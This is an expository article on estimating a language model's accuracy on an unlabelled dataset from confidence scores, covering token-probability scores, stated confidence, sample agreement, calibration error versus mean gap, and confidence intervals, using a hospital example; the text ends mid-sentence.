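# Predicting a language model's accuracy on a dataset from its confidence scores

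## Confidence scores and the problem of missing labels

A language model's accuracy on a dataset is the share of the dataset's questions that it answers correctly. Researchers usually measure it by comparing the model's answers with a list of correct answers, called labels. When a dataset has no labels, each of the model's answers can still have a confidence score, a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. In accuracy estimation, researchers try to use these scores to estimate how many answers are correct.

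Suppose a hospital has collected 5,000 medical questions from its staff and wants to know how often a model answers them correctly. Only specialists can write the labels, and the hospital wants a rough estimate before paying them. Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) wrote *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* for cases like this. They point out that a model can learn a new task from a few worked examples, but much of this advantage is lost if someone has to label a large test set to find out whether it succeeded.

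The hospital could compromise and label a random sample. If the model's true accuracy is p and the specialists label n questions, the accuracy measured on the sample has a standard error (roughly, its typical distance from the true value) of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.7 and n = 100, the standard error is √(0.21/100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. About 95% of such samples would give an accuracy between 61% and 79%. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, so 400 labels reduce it to 2.3 points, and reducing it to 1 point takes 2,100. (About 1,480 would be enough if the hospital needs the accuracy on only these 5,000 questions, and not on future ones like them.) Fu and colleagues compare estimates from confidence scores with small labelled samples of this kind. An estimate is useful if it is more accurate than a sample that would have been expensive to label.

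All the commonly used confidence scores are based on how a language model generates text. The model writes one token, which is a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far, then picks one and appends it. It can pick the most probable token or draw one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable tokens. If pₜ(yₜ) is the probability the model gave to the token it picked at step t, then the product of pₜ(yₜ) over all T steps is the probability of the complete answer.

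### Scores computed from token probabilities

Multiple-choice questions are the easy case. The model gives some probability to each option's letter, and the score is the chosen option's share of the total:

s = p(chosen option) / Σ p(option), summed over the options offered

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.42, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.02 to options A, B, C and D, the other 0.40 goes to tokens that are not options. The confidence score for A is its share of the 0.60 assigned to the four options, or 0.42/0.60 = 0.70. Because the model answers with its most probable option, its score on a four-option question is never below 0.25. The score measures preference among the given options, so it can be 0.70 even when all four are wrong.

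A free-text answer has no list of options to divide by. The usual substitute is the log-probability of the answer, summed over its tokens or averaged over its length:

sum: L = Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ)    average: L / T

(Fu and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the sum, which makes it a negative log-likelihood. It is 0 for an answer with probability 1 and grows as the answer becomes less probable.) If an answer has ten tokens, each with probability 0.9, the log-probabilities sum to −1.05 and the whole answer has probability 0.35. With fifty such tokens, the sum is −5.3 and the probability is about 0.005, although each token is just as probable as before. The average log-probability is −0.105 in both cases. Exponentiating it gives 0.9, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026)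 describes this mean as the most common baseline for a model's confidence.

Averaging token log-probabilities can work much worse than summing them, even though it looks fairer. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) reports the AUROC of each score, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on the mathematics benchmark MATH, the sum had an AUROC of 0.91 and the average 0.41, which is worse than guessing. For the smaller Phi-3.5-Mini, the figures were 0.81 and 0.70. Length probably explains a good part of the difference, because hard problems tend to get long answers and the sum becomes more negative with every token. The experiment also stopped every response at 2,048 tokens, and a response cut off there is both very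 long and likely to lack a final answer.

In either form, the log-probability measures how probable a particular string of tokens is, which is different from how likely the answer is to be true. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, list the reasons. One answer can be worded in many ways, and the probability is divided among them. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant and the method of picking tokens also skew token probabilities. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and most of their tokens matter little to the result. Zollo and colleagues therefore also test a version that averages only over the tokens of the final answer.

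Log-probabilities are also not on the same scale as accuracy. An average of −0.5 over the hospital's 5,000 answers is not a percentage, and no rule of arithmetic converts it into one. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) maps the average log-probability ℓ to a value between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−(2ℓ+3)), where the constants 2 and 3 serve only to put typical values near the middle. An ℓ of −0.5 becomes 0.88, but changing the 3 to a 2 makes it 0.73. The ranking of the answers and the AUROC stay the same, but anyone who read the mean as an accuracy would lower their estimate by 15 points even though the model's answers had not changed. For the same reason, Fu and colleagues use mean confidence as an accuracy estimate only on multiple-choice tasks.

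Entropy takes in the whole next-token distribution, including the tokens that the model did not pick:

Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

If a model picks a token with probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 when one other token has the rest of the probability and 2.65 when fifty tokens share it evenly. The log-probability of the picked token is the same in both cases. High entropy means low confidence, so the sign has to be reversed before entropy can serve as a confidence score. Each token has its own entropy, so the user must also choose a summary such as the mean, the maximum or the sum. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found no summary that was reliably best. In the terms of Hu and colleagues, entropy measures uncertainty (how widely belief spreads over all possible answers) more than confidence in one particular answer.

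Commercial interfaces return probabilities for at most the 20 most probable tokens, so Memoli Buffa and Del Corro add up only the terms for those tokens. In the example with fifty rivals, this would be a bad approximation, giving 1.22 instead of 2.65. But using the full vocabulary made little difference to their results, so distributions that flat must be uncommon in practice, or at least unimportant.

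### Scores computed from the text alone

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to prompt the model to write a number from 0 to 100 beside its answer, then divide that number by 100. The score is nominally on the right scale, but nothing in the procedure ties it to the probabilities that produced the answer. Hu and colleagues recount that in the original experiments on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, stated confidence exceeded accuracy for every model tested. Training methods that encourage models to express doubt have since reduced this overconfidence but not eliminated it.

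A related score is computed by asking the model, "Are you confident you can answer this question correctly?", and taking p(YES) / (p(YES) + p(NO)) from the probabilities of the two replies. This is the multiple-choice formula with two options, and unlike a confidence number stated by the model, it requires token probabilities. It is faster than the log-probability, which can't be computed until the answer is complete. On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Nguyen timed a version that adds retrieved reference text where relevant at 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, compared with 1.5 to 4.8 seconds for the log-probability.

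Agreement among repeated samples requires no probabilities and no self-description. The user draws k responses to the same question, keeps one as the answer, and counts how many of the others match it:

s = (number of matching responses) / (k − 1)

Two numerical answers match if they are equal. For free text, Zollo and colleagues use a second, smaller model to check that each answer implies the other. The score estimates the probability that a new response would give the same answer. A model that gives the same wrong dose every time therefore has perfect agreement, and Zollo and colleagues state that the score is not a probability of correctness.

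This score also takes the most computation. Ten extra responses per question would mean 55,000 generations for the hospital, and where the true agreement is 0.7, the score for a single question would still have a standard error of 14 points. Estimating the average agreement across questions takes far fewer responses. Comparing two responses gives only a 0 or a 1, but Zollo and colleagues show that this estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. With just two responses to each of the 5,000 questions, the hospital would know the model's mean agreement with a standard error of at most 0.7 points, though it would not yet know the model's accuracy.

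| Score | Access needed | Cost per question | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability over answer options | Probabilities of the option tokens | One step of computation, plus any reasoning before it | 1/K to 1 for K options |
| Summed log-probability | Probability of each generated token | One answer | −∞ to 0 |
| Length-averaged log-probability | Probability of each generated token | One answer | −∞ to 0; 0 to 1 with the logarithm undone |
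| Next-token entropy, per token | Whole distribution, or its top 20 tokens | One answer | 0 to 11.5 for 100,000 tokens; 0 to 3.0 for the top 20 |
| Stated confidence | Text | One answer and a few more tokens | 0 to 1 |
| Yes-or-no self-assessment | Probabilities of two tokens | One extra step | 0 to 1 |
| Agreement | Text | k answers | 0 to 1, in steps of 1/(k − 1) |

### What commercial interfaces expose in 2026

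Most of these scores need token probabilities, which the companies with the strongest closed models have largely stopped supplying. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, lists log-probabilities among the parameters to remove from a request unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so those two return no log-probabilities. Turning reasoning off is a poor solution if the hospital plans to use the model with reasoning on, because the scores would come from a system with a different accuracy. Computing entropy also requires the probabilities of alternative tokens. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested the GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 models could get the log-probability of the chosen token, but on several of those models, requesting two or more alternatives caused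 a server error.

Google added log-probabilities to Gemini and then stopped returning them for newer models within about a year. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced the feature on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. Users in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later found that requests to the Gemini 3 previews had suddenly begun to fail. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a fault and was told that it was intended and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models".

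xAI's *Chat Completions* reference offers up to eight alternatives per token on older Grok models, but from grok-4.20 onwards the interface silently ignores the request. Anthropic's interface for software written for OpenAI's models does likewise: according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, it ignores the parameter and always leaves the field in the response empty. The same page bears on agreement. Each call returns exactly one response, and Claude models from 4.7 onwards reject any temperature below 1, so a user can still sample repeatedly, but one call at a time and at a fixed temperature.

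By contrast, anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read every probability, including those of the reasoning tokens. DeepInfra, a company that hosts models, returns up to 20 alternatives per token, and so does DeepSeek, according to its *Chat Completions API* reference. However, DeepSeek's V4 models reason by default, and its *Thinking Mode* page doesn't specify whether the API returns log-probabilities in that mode. The page does state that temperature has no effect there.

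A hospital that wants one of the strongest closed models is therefore mostly limited to stated confidence and agreement, while a hospital that accepts an open model can compute any score in the table. Researchers face the same constraint, and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, Zollo and colleagues, and Nguyen all ran their experiments on open-weight models with 20 billion parameters or fewer.

Whichever score the hospital chooses, it ends up with 5,000 numbers, and it can't tell from any one of them whether the corresponding answer is right. That may not matter, because the hospital wants a single figure for the whole set, and a score that is too high on one question can offset a score that is too low on another. But the errors might all be in the same direction, in which case collecting more scores would not help. Fu and colleagues also allow the use of labelled questions from other tasks, on which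 the same model's answers have already been checked. With or without those labelled questions, how well can the hospital estimate the share of correct answers from the whole set of scores?

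## Calibration of single answers and calibration of whole datasets

Confidence scores can be wrong about most individual answers and still average out to the model's accuracy. They can also separate correct answers from wrong ones perfectly and still average 26 points above it. The hospital's estimate therefore depends on which of these properties its scores have, and the usual measures of confidence describe different properties.

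### Definitions

Let sᵢ be the confidence score of answer i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let cᵢ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A model has example-level calibration if

P(c = 1 | s = v) = v, for every value v that the scores take

For example, 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this ideal. Few answers share exactly the same score, so researchers sort them into groups of similar confidence, often 15, and compute

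ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |conf(m) − acc(m)|

Here N is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in group m, and conf(m) and acc(m) are the group's average confidence and accuracy. The absolute value removes the sign of each group's error, so an ECE of 0.10 can come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture of the two.

The mean gap keeps the direction and ignores the groups:

G = (1/N) Σᵢ (sᵢ − cᵢ) = average confidence − accuracy

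Discrimination, which AUROC measures, depends only on the order of the scores. (A correct and a wrong answer with the same score count as half a success.)

Dataset-level calibration is a property of an estimator, meaning any rule that turns all the confidence scores on a dataset D into a predicted accuracy Â(D). If A(D) is the true accuracy, the estimator has dataset-level calibration on a stated collection of datasets when

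Â(D) = A(D), for every D in the collection

For average confidence, this means the mean gap is zero on each dataset separately. The collection of datasets is part of the definition because an estimator can be right on medical exams but wrong on mathematics.

### Why the mean gap is at most the ECE

In the ECE formula, nₘ · (conf(m) − acc(m)) is the sum of sᵢ − cᵢ over the answers in group m. Call this sum Rₘ. *Beyond ECE* uses the same step to rewrite the ECE as a sum of absolute group totals, as *Beyond ECE* (2026) shows in its appendix:

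ECE = (1/N) Σₘ |Rₘ|    G = (1/N) Σₘ Rₘ

By the triangle inequality, |G| ≤ ECE, with equality when no two groups err in opposite directions. For example, a model that is overconfident at every confidence level has an ECE equal to its mean gap.

Let O be the sum of the positive Rₘ divided by N, and let U be the absolute value of the sum of the negative Rₘ, also divided by N. Then ECE = O + U and the mean gap G = O − U, so underconfidence offsets overconfidence in the mean gap but adds to the ECE.

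Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019) proved the same bound in different terms in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*. They took the average confidence s on wrong answers, weighted by the share of wrong answers, and subtracted the average doubt (1 − s) on correct answers, weighted by the share of correct answers. This difference equals the mean gap, s − c averaged over all answers, because a wrong answer (c = 0) adds s and a correct answer (c = 1) adds s − 1.

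The bound holds for any choice of groups. With a single group, the ECE equals the absolute mean gap, and splitting groups never lowers it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that an ECE computed from groups never exceeds the exact one and can be far below it. Chance errors, however, tend to raise the measured ECE. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* that estimates from finite data are biased and highly variable. Suppose the hospital's model is perfectly calibrated and its 5,000 answers form 15 equal groups, all with a true accuracy near 70%. Each group's measured accuracy would differ from the true value by about 2 percentage points on average, giving an ECE near 0.02. The mean gap would typically be only half a point, because chance errors in different groups partly cancel.

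A small ECE therefore guarantees a small mean gap, but only on the data used to compute it. Computing the ECE requires labels. The hospital has none, so it would have to rely on an ECE from other datasets.

### Datasets as groups

Fu and colleagues noticed that the error of average confidence over many datasets looks like an ECE. Their measure is the mean absolute error (MAE), which for T datasets is

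MAE = (1/T) Σ_D |conf(D) − acc(D)|

This is the ECE formula with each dataset as a group, except that every dataset has the same weight, whatever its size. The two formulas are identical when the datasets are all the same size.

In an ordinary ECE, an overconfident answer cancels an underconfident one if their scores are similar, even if they come from different datasets, whereas in the MAE they cancel if they come from the same dataset, even if one has a score of 0.9 and the other 0.5. A model can therefore have an ECE of zero and a large MAE, or the reverse.

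In research on algorithmic fairness, a predictor is called multiaccurate if its average prediction matches the average outcome in each of a list of groups. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) contrasts this with multicalibration, which requires calibration at every level of confidence within each group. If the groups are datasets, the hospital needs only multiaccuracy, not multicalibration, for average confidence to match accuracy on each dataset.

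Even multicalibration gives small groups only a weak guarantee. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses a definition that allows a group's squared calibration error to be as large as α divided by the group's share of the data. With α = 0.0001, confidence can typically be off by 1 percentage point for a group that includes all the data, but by 10 points for a group with 1% of it. The guarantee covers only the listed groups, so it doesn't apply to a new dataset like the hospital's.

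### Four invented cases

| Case | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant score | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Opposite errors | 70% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Perfect sorting | 96.3% | 70% | 0.277 | 1 |
| Two datasets, pooled | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |
| The easier dataset alone | 80% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| The harder dataset alone | 80% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.5 |

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, and 70% of the answers are correct. The scores are perfectly calibrated and their average equals the model's accuracy, but they don't distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. They would also stay at 0.7 on a dataset where the model's accuracy was 40%.

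Real scores can come close to this. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested several scores on 10,705 answers from Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024. The confidence that the model stated with its answer took only eight distinct values and had an AUROC not far above chance, yet its ECE was 0.07. A linear classifier that they trained on the model's internal state had an AUROC of about 0.88 and an ECE of 0.22. By the inequality, the average stated confidence was within about 7 points of the accuracy, while the classifier's average could have been up to 22 points off. (Stated confidence from newer models can be much more informative, as the results for GPT-OSS 20B below show.)

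**Opposite errors.** Of 1,000 answers, 500 have confidence 0.9, and 60% of them are correct. The other 500 have confidence 0.5, and 80% of them are correct. The model is 30 points overconfident on the first half and 30 points underconfident on the second, so the ECE is 0.30 and the mean gap is zero. The AUROC is 0.38, which is worse than chance, because the answers with low confidence are more often correct.

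The estimate is exact only because the two halves are the same size. Suppose instead that 800 of the answers had confidence 0.9 and 200 had confidence 0.5, with the same accuracy in each group as before. Average confidence would rise to 82% while accuracy fell to 64%, so the estimate would be 18 points too high.

**Perfect sorting.** Here 700 correct answers have confidence 0.99 and 300 wrong ones have 0.90. The AUROC is 1, but the average confidence is 26.3 points higher than the accuracy. With a threshold between 0.90 and 0.99, the hospital could count the correct answers exactly. As Alves and Vermeersch note, a mapping that preserves the order of the scores can repair poor calibration but can't add discrimination that the scores lack. Learning the mapping or the threshold requires labelled answers from some source.

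If a model has confidence 0.8 on every answer in two datasets of equal size, and its accuracy is 90% on one and 70% on the other, it is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. But using its average confidence to predict its accuracy on either dataset gives an error of 10 percentage points.

This last case is the most worrying for the hospital, because labeling the pooled data would not expose the problem unless someone also compared the datasets. Fedorova and colleagues measured a similar problem in answers to computer-security questions from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, after adjusting its confidence scores to be calibrated within each topic. Among answers with scores between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the scores looked well calibrated. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers and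 90.6% when it did not, although average confidence was about 76% in both groups. The accuracy estimate for a dataset containing only questions from the first group would be 26 points too high.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, built a similar example from synthetic data. The true probability was higher than the stated confidence in one cluster of inputs, lower in another, and equal to it in a third. At a confidence of 0.5, for example, the true probabilities were 0.73, 0.27 and 0.50. Yet the overall plot of accuracy against confidence showed nearly perfect calibration. They then tested twelve language models on four benchmarks and found that such hidden regions were common, though some models were off in much the same direction throughout a benchmark. Differences in task difficulty are one likely cause of these regions. Michael, BenShushan,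 Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, report that models are overconfident on average but underconfident on the easiest tasks.

Labels for the right groups can improve calibration beyond those groups. When Fedorova and colleagues corrected the scores using only features of the written reasoning, calibration also improved across topics. Calibration errors that differ between datasets may therefore partly follow from traits of the answers that are observable without labels.

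### Expected accuracy on one question

In all these cases, cᵢ is the correctness of one particular answer. A language model that samples its tokens can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore propose a different target, the model's expected accuracy on a question x:

μ(x) = P(a newly sampled answer to x is correct)

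A score is called capability-calibrated if it equals μ(x), the model's expected accuracy over repeated attempts at question x. If a model answers a dosage question correctly in 60% of attempts, the ideal capability score is 0.6. The ideal score for any one of those answers is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

Yang and colleagues work out the difference for squared error, also known as the Brier score:

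average of (s − c)² over sampled answers = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

When s = μ = 0.6, the error against the capability target is zero, but the expected error against a single answer is 0.24. This 0.24 is the variance of correctness, and no score that depends only on the question can remove it.

For a whole dataset, the two targets are nearly the same. The average of μ(x) over all questions is the model's average accuracy over many runs of the dataset. If the answers are sampled independently, the accuracy of a single run varies around that average with a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√N, where N is the number of questions. This limit is 0.7 percentage points for the hospital's 5,000 questions and 5.3 for a set of 90. So a score that predicts expected accuracy well also estimates dataset accuracy well, and the hospital can compute the score before the model answers any questions.

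To measure μ(x), Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers to every question in seven datasets from three open-weight models: Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off, and GPT-OSS 20B. They prompted each model to state its probability of answering correctly, without showing it an answer. They also tested the yes-or-no self-assessment and a probe, a small linear classifier that predicts μ(x) from the model's internal activations. The probe had the lowest squared error on all seven datasets for Olmo and on five for Qwen. For GPT-OSS 20B, stated confidence had the lowest squared error on all seven, usually after a correction fitted on labelled questions from the same benchmark.

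The inequality makes each of their ECE figures an upper limit on the error of average confidence. If the ECE is 0.169, average confidence differs from the mean expected accuracy by at most 16.9 percentage points.

| Dataset | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, corrected | GPT-OSS 20B: accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 3.1% | 0.549 | 0.021 | 3.9% | 0.359 | 0.025 |
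| AIME 2024–2026 | 21.0% | 0.521 | 0.175 | 69.1% | 0.109 | 0.046 |
| GPQA | 49.7% | 0.382 | 0.095 | 67.0% | 0.126 | 0.056 |
| TriviaQA | 60.4% | 0.276 | 0.028 | 65.1% | 0.169 | 0.024 |
| MMLU | 79.4% | 0.111 | 0.018 | 84.4% | 0.073 | 0.040 |
| MATH-500 | 83.0% | 0.088 | 0.015 | 95.7% | 0.005 | 0.026 |
| GSM8K | 93.6% | 0.018 | 0.017 | 95.8% | 0.012 | 0.005 |

For GPT-OSS 20B, average stated confidence was within about half a point of its actual accuracy on MATH-500, but between 28 and 36 points too high on SimpleQA Verified. The lower limit follows because total underconfidence, U, can't exceed the model's accuracy of 0.039, so the mean gap is at least 0.359 − 2 × 0.039 = 0.281.

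The correction, isotonic regression, uses labelled questions to learn a new value for each score and never reverses the order of two scores. It corrects scores that are too high or too low overall but does little to improve how they rank questions. For Qwen on SimpleQA Verified, it cut the ECE from 0.549 to 0.021, while the rank correlation between score and expected accuracy rose only from 0.02 to 0.04. Much as in the constant-score case, the corrected scores average close to the model's accuracy but give almost no information about individual questions.

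Without labels from the same benchmark, the predicted accuracy can be badly wrong. Yang and colleagues trained a probe for GPT-OSS 20B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and applied it to SimpleQA Verified, where the model's accuracy was 3.9%. The probe's mean squared error was 0.86. Because no single error can exceed 1, the average absolute error was at least 0.86. Correct answers can account for at most 0.039 of that, and the rest comes from confidence in wrong answers, so the probe's average confidence must have been at least 82%.

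Changing the temperature did much less harm. Across three datasets and three temperatures for each model, the mean expected accuracy stayed within 1.2 points of its value at the recommended temperature. Expected accuracy on individual questions changed far more. When Yang and colleagues lowered the temperature of GPT-OSS 20B from 1.0 to 0.25 on TriviaQA, the dataset mean rose by 0.6 points, while expected accuracy on a single question typically changed by 14 points.

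### Levels and order across datasets

An estimator tested on several datasets can also be judged by its MAE or by the correlation between predicted and true accuracy. The MAE measures how far the predictions are from the true accuracies on average. The correlation measures whether higher predictions go with higher accuracies, so it is unaffected if every prediction is too high by the same amount or if the predictions are spread over too narrow a range.

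| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Dataset 5 | MAE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | | |
| Overconfident estimator | 76% | 79% | 85% | 88% | 92% | 24 points | 0.99 |
| Same guess every time | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 12 points | undefined |

In this invented example, the overconfident estimator ranks all five datasets correctly, but its accuracy estimates are off by 12 to 36 points. Guessing 60% for every dataset gives half the MAE but can't distinguish the datasets. The overconfident estimator is still more useful to someone who has labels for a few similar datasets. Fitting a straight line through these five points reduces its MAE to just over 1 point, though the error on a sixth dataset would probably be larger.

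If the hospital had question sets from five departments and wanted to send the one with the lowest accuracy to its specialists first, it would only need estimates that rank the sets correctly. To decide whether the model is accurate enough to use, it needs an estimate close to the model's true accuracy. With only one dataset, it also can't compute a correlation between estimated and true accuracy.

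A single unusual dataset can also produce a high correlation. For the seven accuracies of GPT-OSS 20B in the earlier table, an estimator that predicts 40% for SimpleQA Verified and 80% for each of the others would have a correlation of 0.91 with the true accuracies and an MAE of 15.8 points. Its predictions separate one very hard dataset from the rest but do not distinguish among the other six, whose true accuracies range from 65% to 96%.

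## Estimates from the mean, from a threshold and from a difference

The simplest way for the hospital to estimate the model's accuracy is to average the model's 5,000 confidence scores. This estimator, called average confidence, uses no labels. If the hospital also has labelled questions from elsewhere (source data), it can use two other methods. It can learn a confidence threshold on the source data and estimate accuracy as the share of its own questions that score above the threshold. Or it can measure how far mean confidence falls between the source data and its own questions, and subtract that drop from the model's accuracy on the source data. All three estimates can be calculated in a spreadsheet, and they can differ by ten percentage points or more.

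### Average confidence

For years, researchers used average confidence as a baseline for new methods to beat and said little about when it should work. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, supplied the argument. It starts from one strong premise, that the scores have example-level calibration on the target data. Averaging over all target questions then gives

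accuracy = E[ P(c = 1 | s) ] = E[ s ]

where E stands for the average over those questions. The first step holds for any scores, because overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies at each confidence level. The second step uses the premise. The mean of a random sample of scores is therefore an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

The estimate is also consistent, meaning that it approaches the true accuracy as the number of questions n grows, provided that the questions are independent draws from one population. A score between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square. The variance of a single score is therefore at most μ(1 − μ), where μ is the expected score, and that product never exceeds 1/4. Hence

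Var(mean of n scores) ≤ 1/(4n)

With 5,000 questions, the standard deviation is at most 0.7 percentage points.

The quantity μ(1 − μ) is also the variance of a single label. So if calibration were perfect, 5,000 unlabelled answers would give an estimate of the model's long-run accuracy at least as precise as one from 5,000 labelled answers. The hospital would then not need specialists to label the answers, but it can't check whether calibration is perfect without labels.

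The estimate is correct whenever the mean gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. Calibration at every confidence level is a stronger condition, and it keeps the estimate correct when the mix of high and low scores changes.

### An interval around the estimate

Even perfectly calibrated scores don't fix the number of correct answers, just as ten fair coins don't always land with five heads up. To put an interval around the estimate, Kivimäki and colleagues add a premise: given the scores, whether one answer is correct carries no information about whether another is. Each answer is then a coin toss with its own bias, and the number of correct answers K follows a Poisson binomial distribution:

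P(K = k) = Σ_A ( Π_{i in A} sᵢ · Π_{j not in A} (1 − sⱼ) ), summed over every set A of k answers

mean of K = Σᵢ sᵢ    variance of K = Σᵢ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)

There are too many sets to add up one by one, but an algorithm based on the fast Fourier transform computes the exact distribution almost instantly.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9 and 40 answers a confidence of 0.5. The expected number correct is 54 + 20 = 74. The variance is 60 × 0.09 + 40 × 0.25 = 15.4, so the standard deviation is 3.9 answers, and a 95% interval extends 7.7 points either side of 74%. If every answer had a confidence of 0.74, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would widen to 8.6 points either side, because scores near 0 or 1 add less variance. With 5,000 questions and the original mix of scores, the interval would shrink to 1.1 points either side.

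Real questions often break the independence premise. Five questions about one drug may all depend on the same fact, and a model that has the fact wrong will miss several together. The variance then has an extra term:

variance of K = Σᵢ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + 2 Σ_{i<j} Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ)

where the covariances are those that remain once the scores are known. Dependence leaves the expected total at 74, so the estimate itself doesn't move, but positive covariances make the interval too narrow. If the 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, each with three scores of 0.9 and two of 0.5, and correctness within a group has a correlation of 0.2, the variance rises from 15.4 to 26.8 and the interval from about 8 points to about 10.

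A weak correlation across the whole dataset widens the interval more. If every pair among the hospital's 5,000 answers had a correlation of 0.02, the interval would be almost 11 points on either side instead of 1.1, and collecting more questions of the same kind would barely narrow it. Anything that makes a model slightly worse on an entire specialty, such as training data that predate a change in treatment guidelines, could have this effect.

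### Tests of average confidence

Kivimäki and colleagues first tested the interval on simulated scores. They drew mostly high scores and marked each answer correct with a probability equal to its score, so the scores were calibrated by construction. Accuracy was 89.7% in the original data and 83.8% in a shifted version with fewer high scores. They ran 10,000 trials for each batch size from 100 to 500, and their 95% intervals contained the batch's true accuracy roughly 95% of the time.

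That experiment checks the arithmetic but doesn't show how often real scores are calibrated. For a harder test, they trained seven standard classifiers, none of them neural networks, to predict a yes-or-no label from two numbers. The training data had 100,000 examples, 20% of them hard. They used 25,000 more examples to correct the scores with isotonic regression. Then they raised the share of hard examples in steps to 60% and, at each step, estimated accuracy on 1,000 random batches of 500 examples.

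When the true boundary between the two labels was a straight line, average confidence with corrected scores was off by 1.3 points on average. About 1 point of this is chance variation within a batch of 500, which would remain even if the scores were perfect. When the boundary was a circle, the accuracy of two of the simpler models, logistic regression and naive Bayes, fell from 80% to 52%, and average confidence was off by 27 and 15 points respectively. Both models' calibration error on the unshifted data had been less than half a point after the correction. For the other five models, the error of average confidence stayed between 0.9 and 1.5 points throughout.

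Across models and degrees of shift, the error of the estimate rose almost in a straight line with the calibration error on the target data. The correlation was 0.98 for the straight boundary and 0.99 for the circle with corrected scores, and 0.58 and 0.92 with raw ones. This is no surprise for models that err in the same direction at every confidence level, because their ECE equals the error of average confidence. (The two failed models also stretch the range in the circle experiment, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.)

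Kivimäki and colleagues find the result encouraging because it reduces accuracy estimation to calibration, a problem that many researchers already study. It is less encouraging for the hospital, which needs to know the calibration error on its own unlabelled questions. Logistic regression shows that a low calibration error on the source data can be a poor guide to that error.

### Precision, recall and F1

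Accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is rare. A model that never flags a dangerous prescription will be right about nearly all prescriptions. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, extended the method to measures that treat the two kinds of error separately. Here s is the calibrated probability that a case is truly positive, whatever the model answered. For the n₊ cases that the model flags and the rest that it does not, the expected counts are

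true positives: TP = Σ s over flagged cases
false positives: FP = Σ (1 − s) over flagged cases
missed positives: FN = Σ s over unflagged cases

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, recall is the share of truly positive cases that the model flags, and F1 combines the two:

precision = TP / n₊    recall ≈ TP / (TP + FN)    F1 ≈ 2·TP / (TP + FN + n₊)

Suppose the model flags 20 of 100 prescriptions, each with s = 0.8, and passes 80, each with s = 0.1. The expected counts are then 16 for TP, 4 for FP and 8 for FN. Estimated accuracy is 88%, but estimated precision is 80%, recall 67% and F1 73%. The formulas for recall and F1 are approximate because they divide one expected count by another. In simulations, the approximation added an error of less than 0.1 points on average for batches of at least 100 cases. For smaller batches, or to get an interval, the user can compute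 the whole distribution of the measure from the Poisson binomial distributions of the counts.

This second study also used real data. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues trained a model on each of eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of tables in which the test data differ from the training data, and estimated its performance on 1,000 batches of 500. On test data from the same distribution as the training data, the estimated accuracy was off by at most 0.41 points. The results on the shifted data were mixed:

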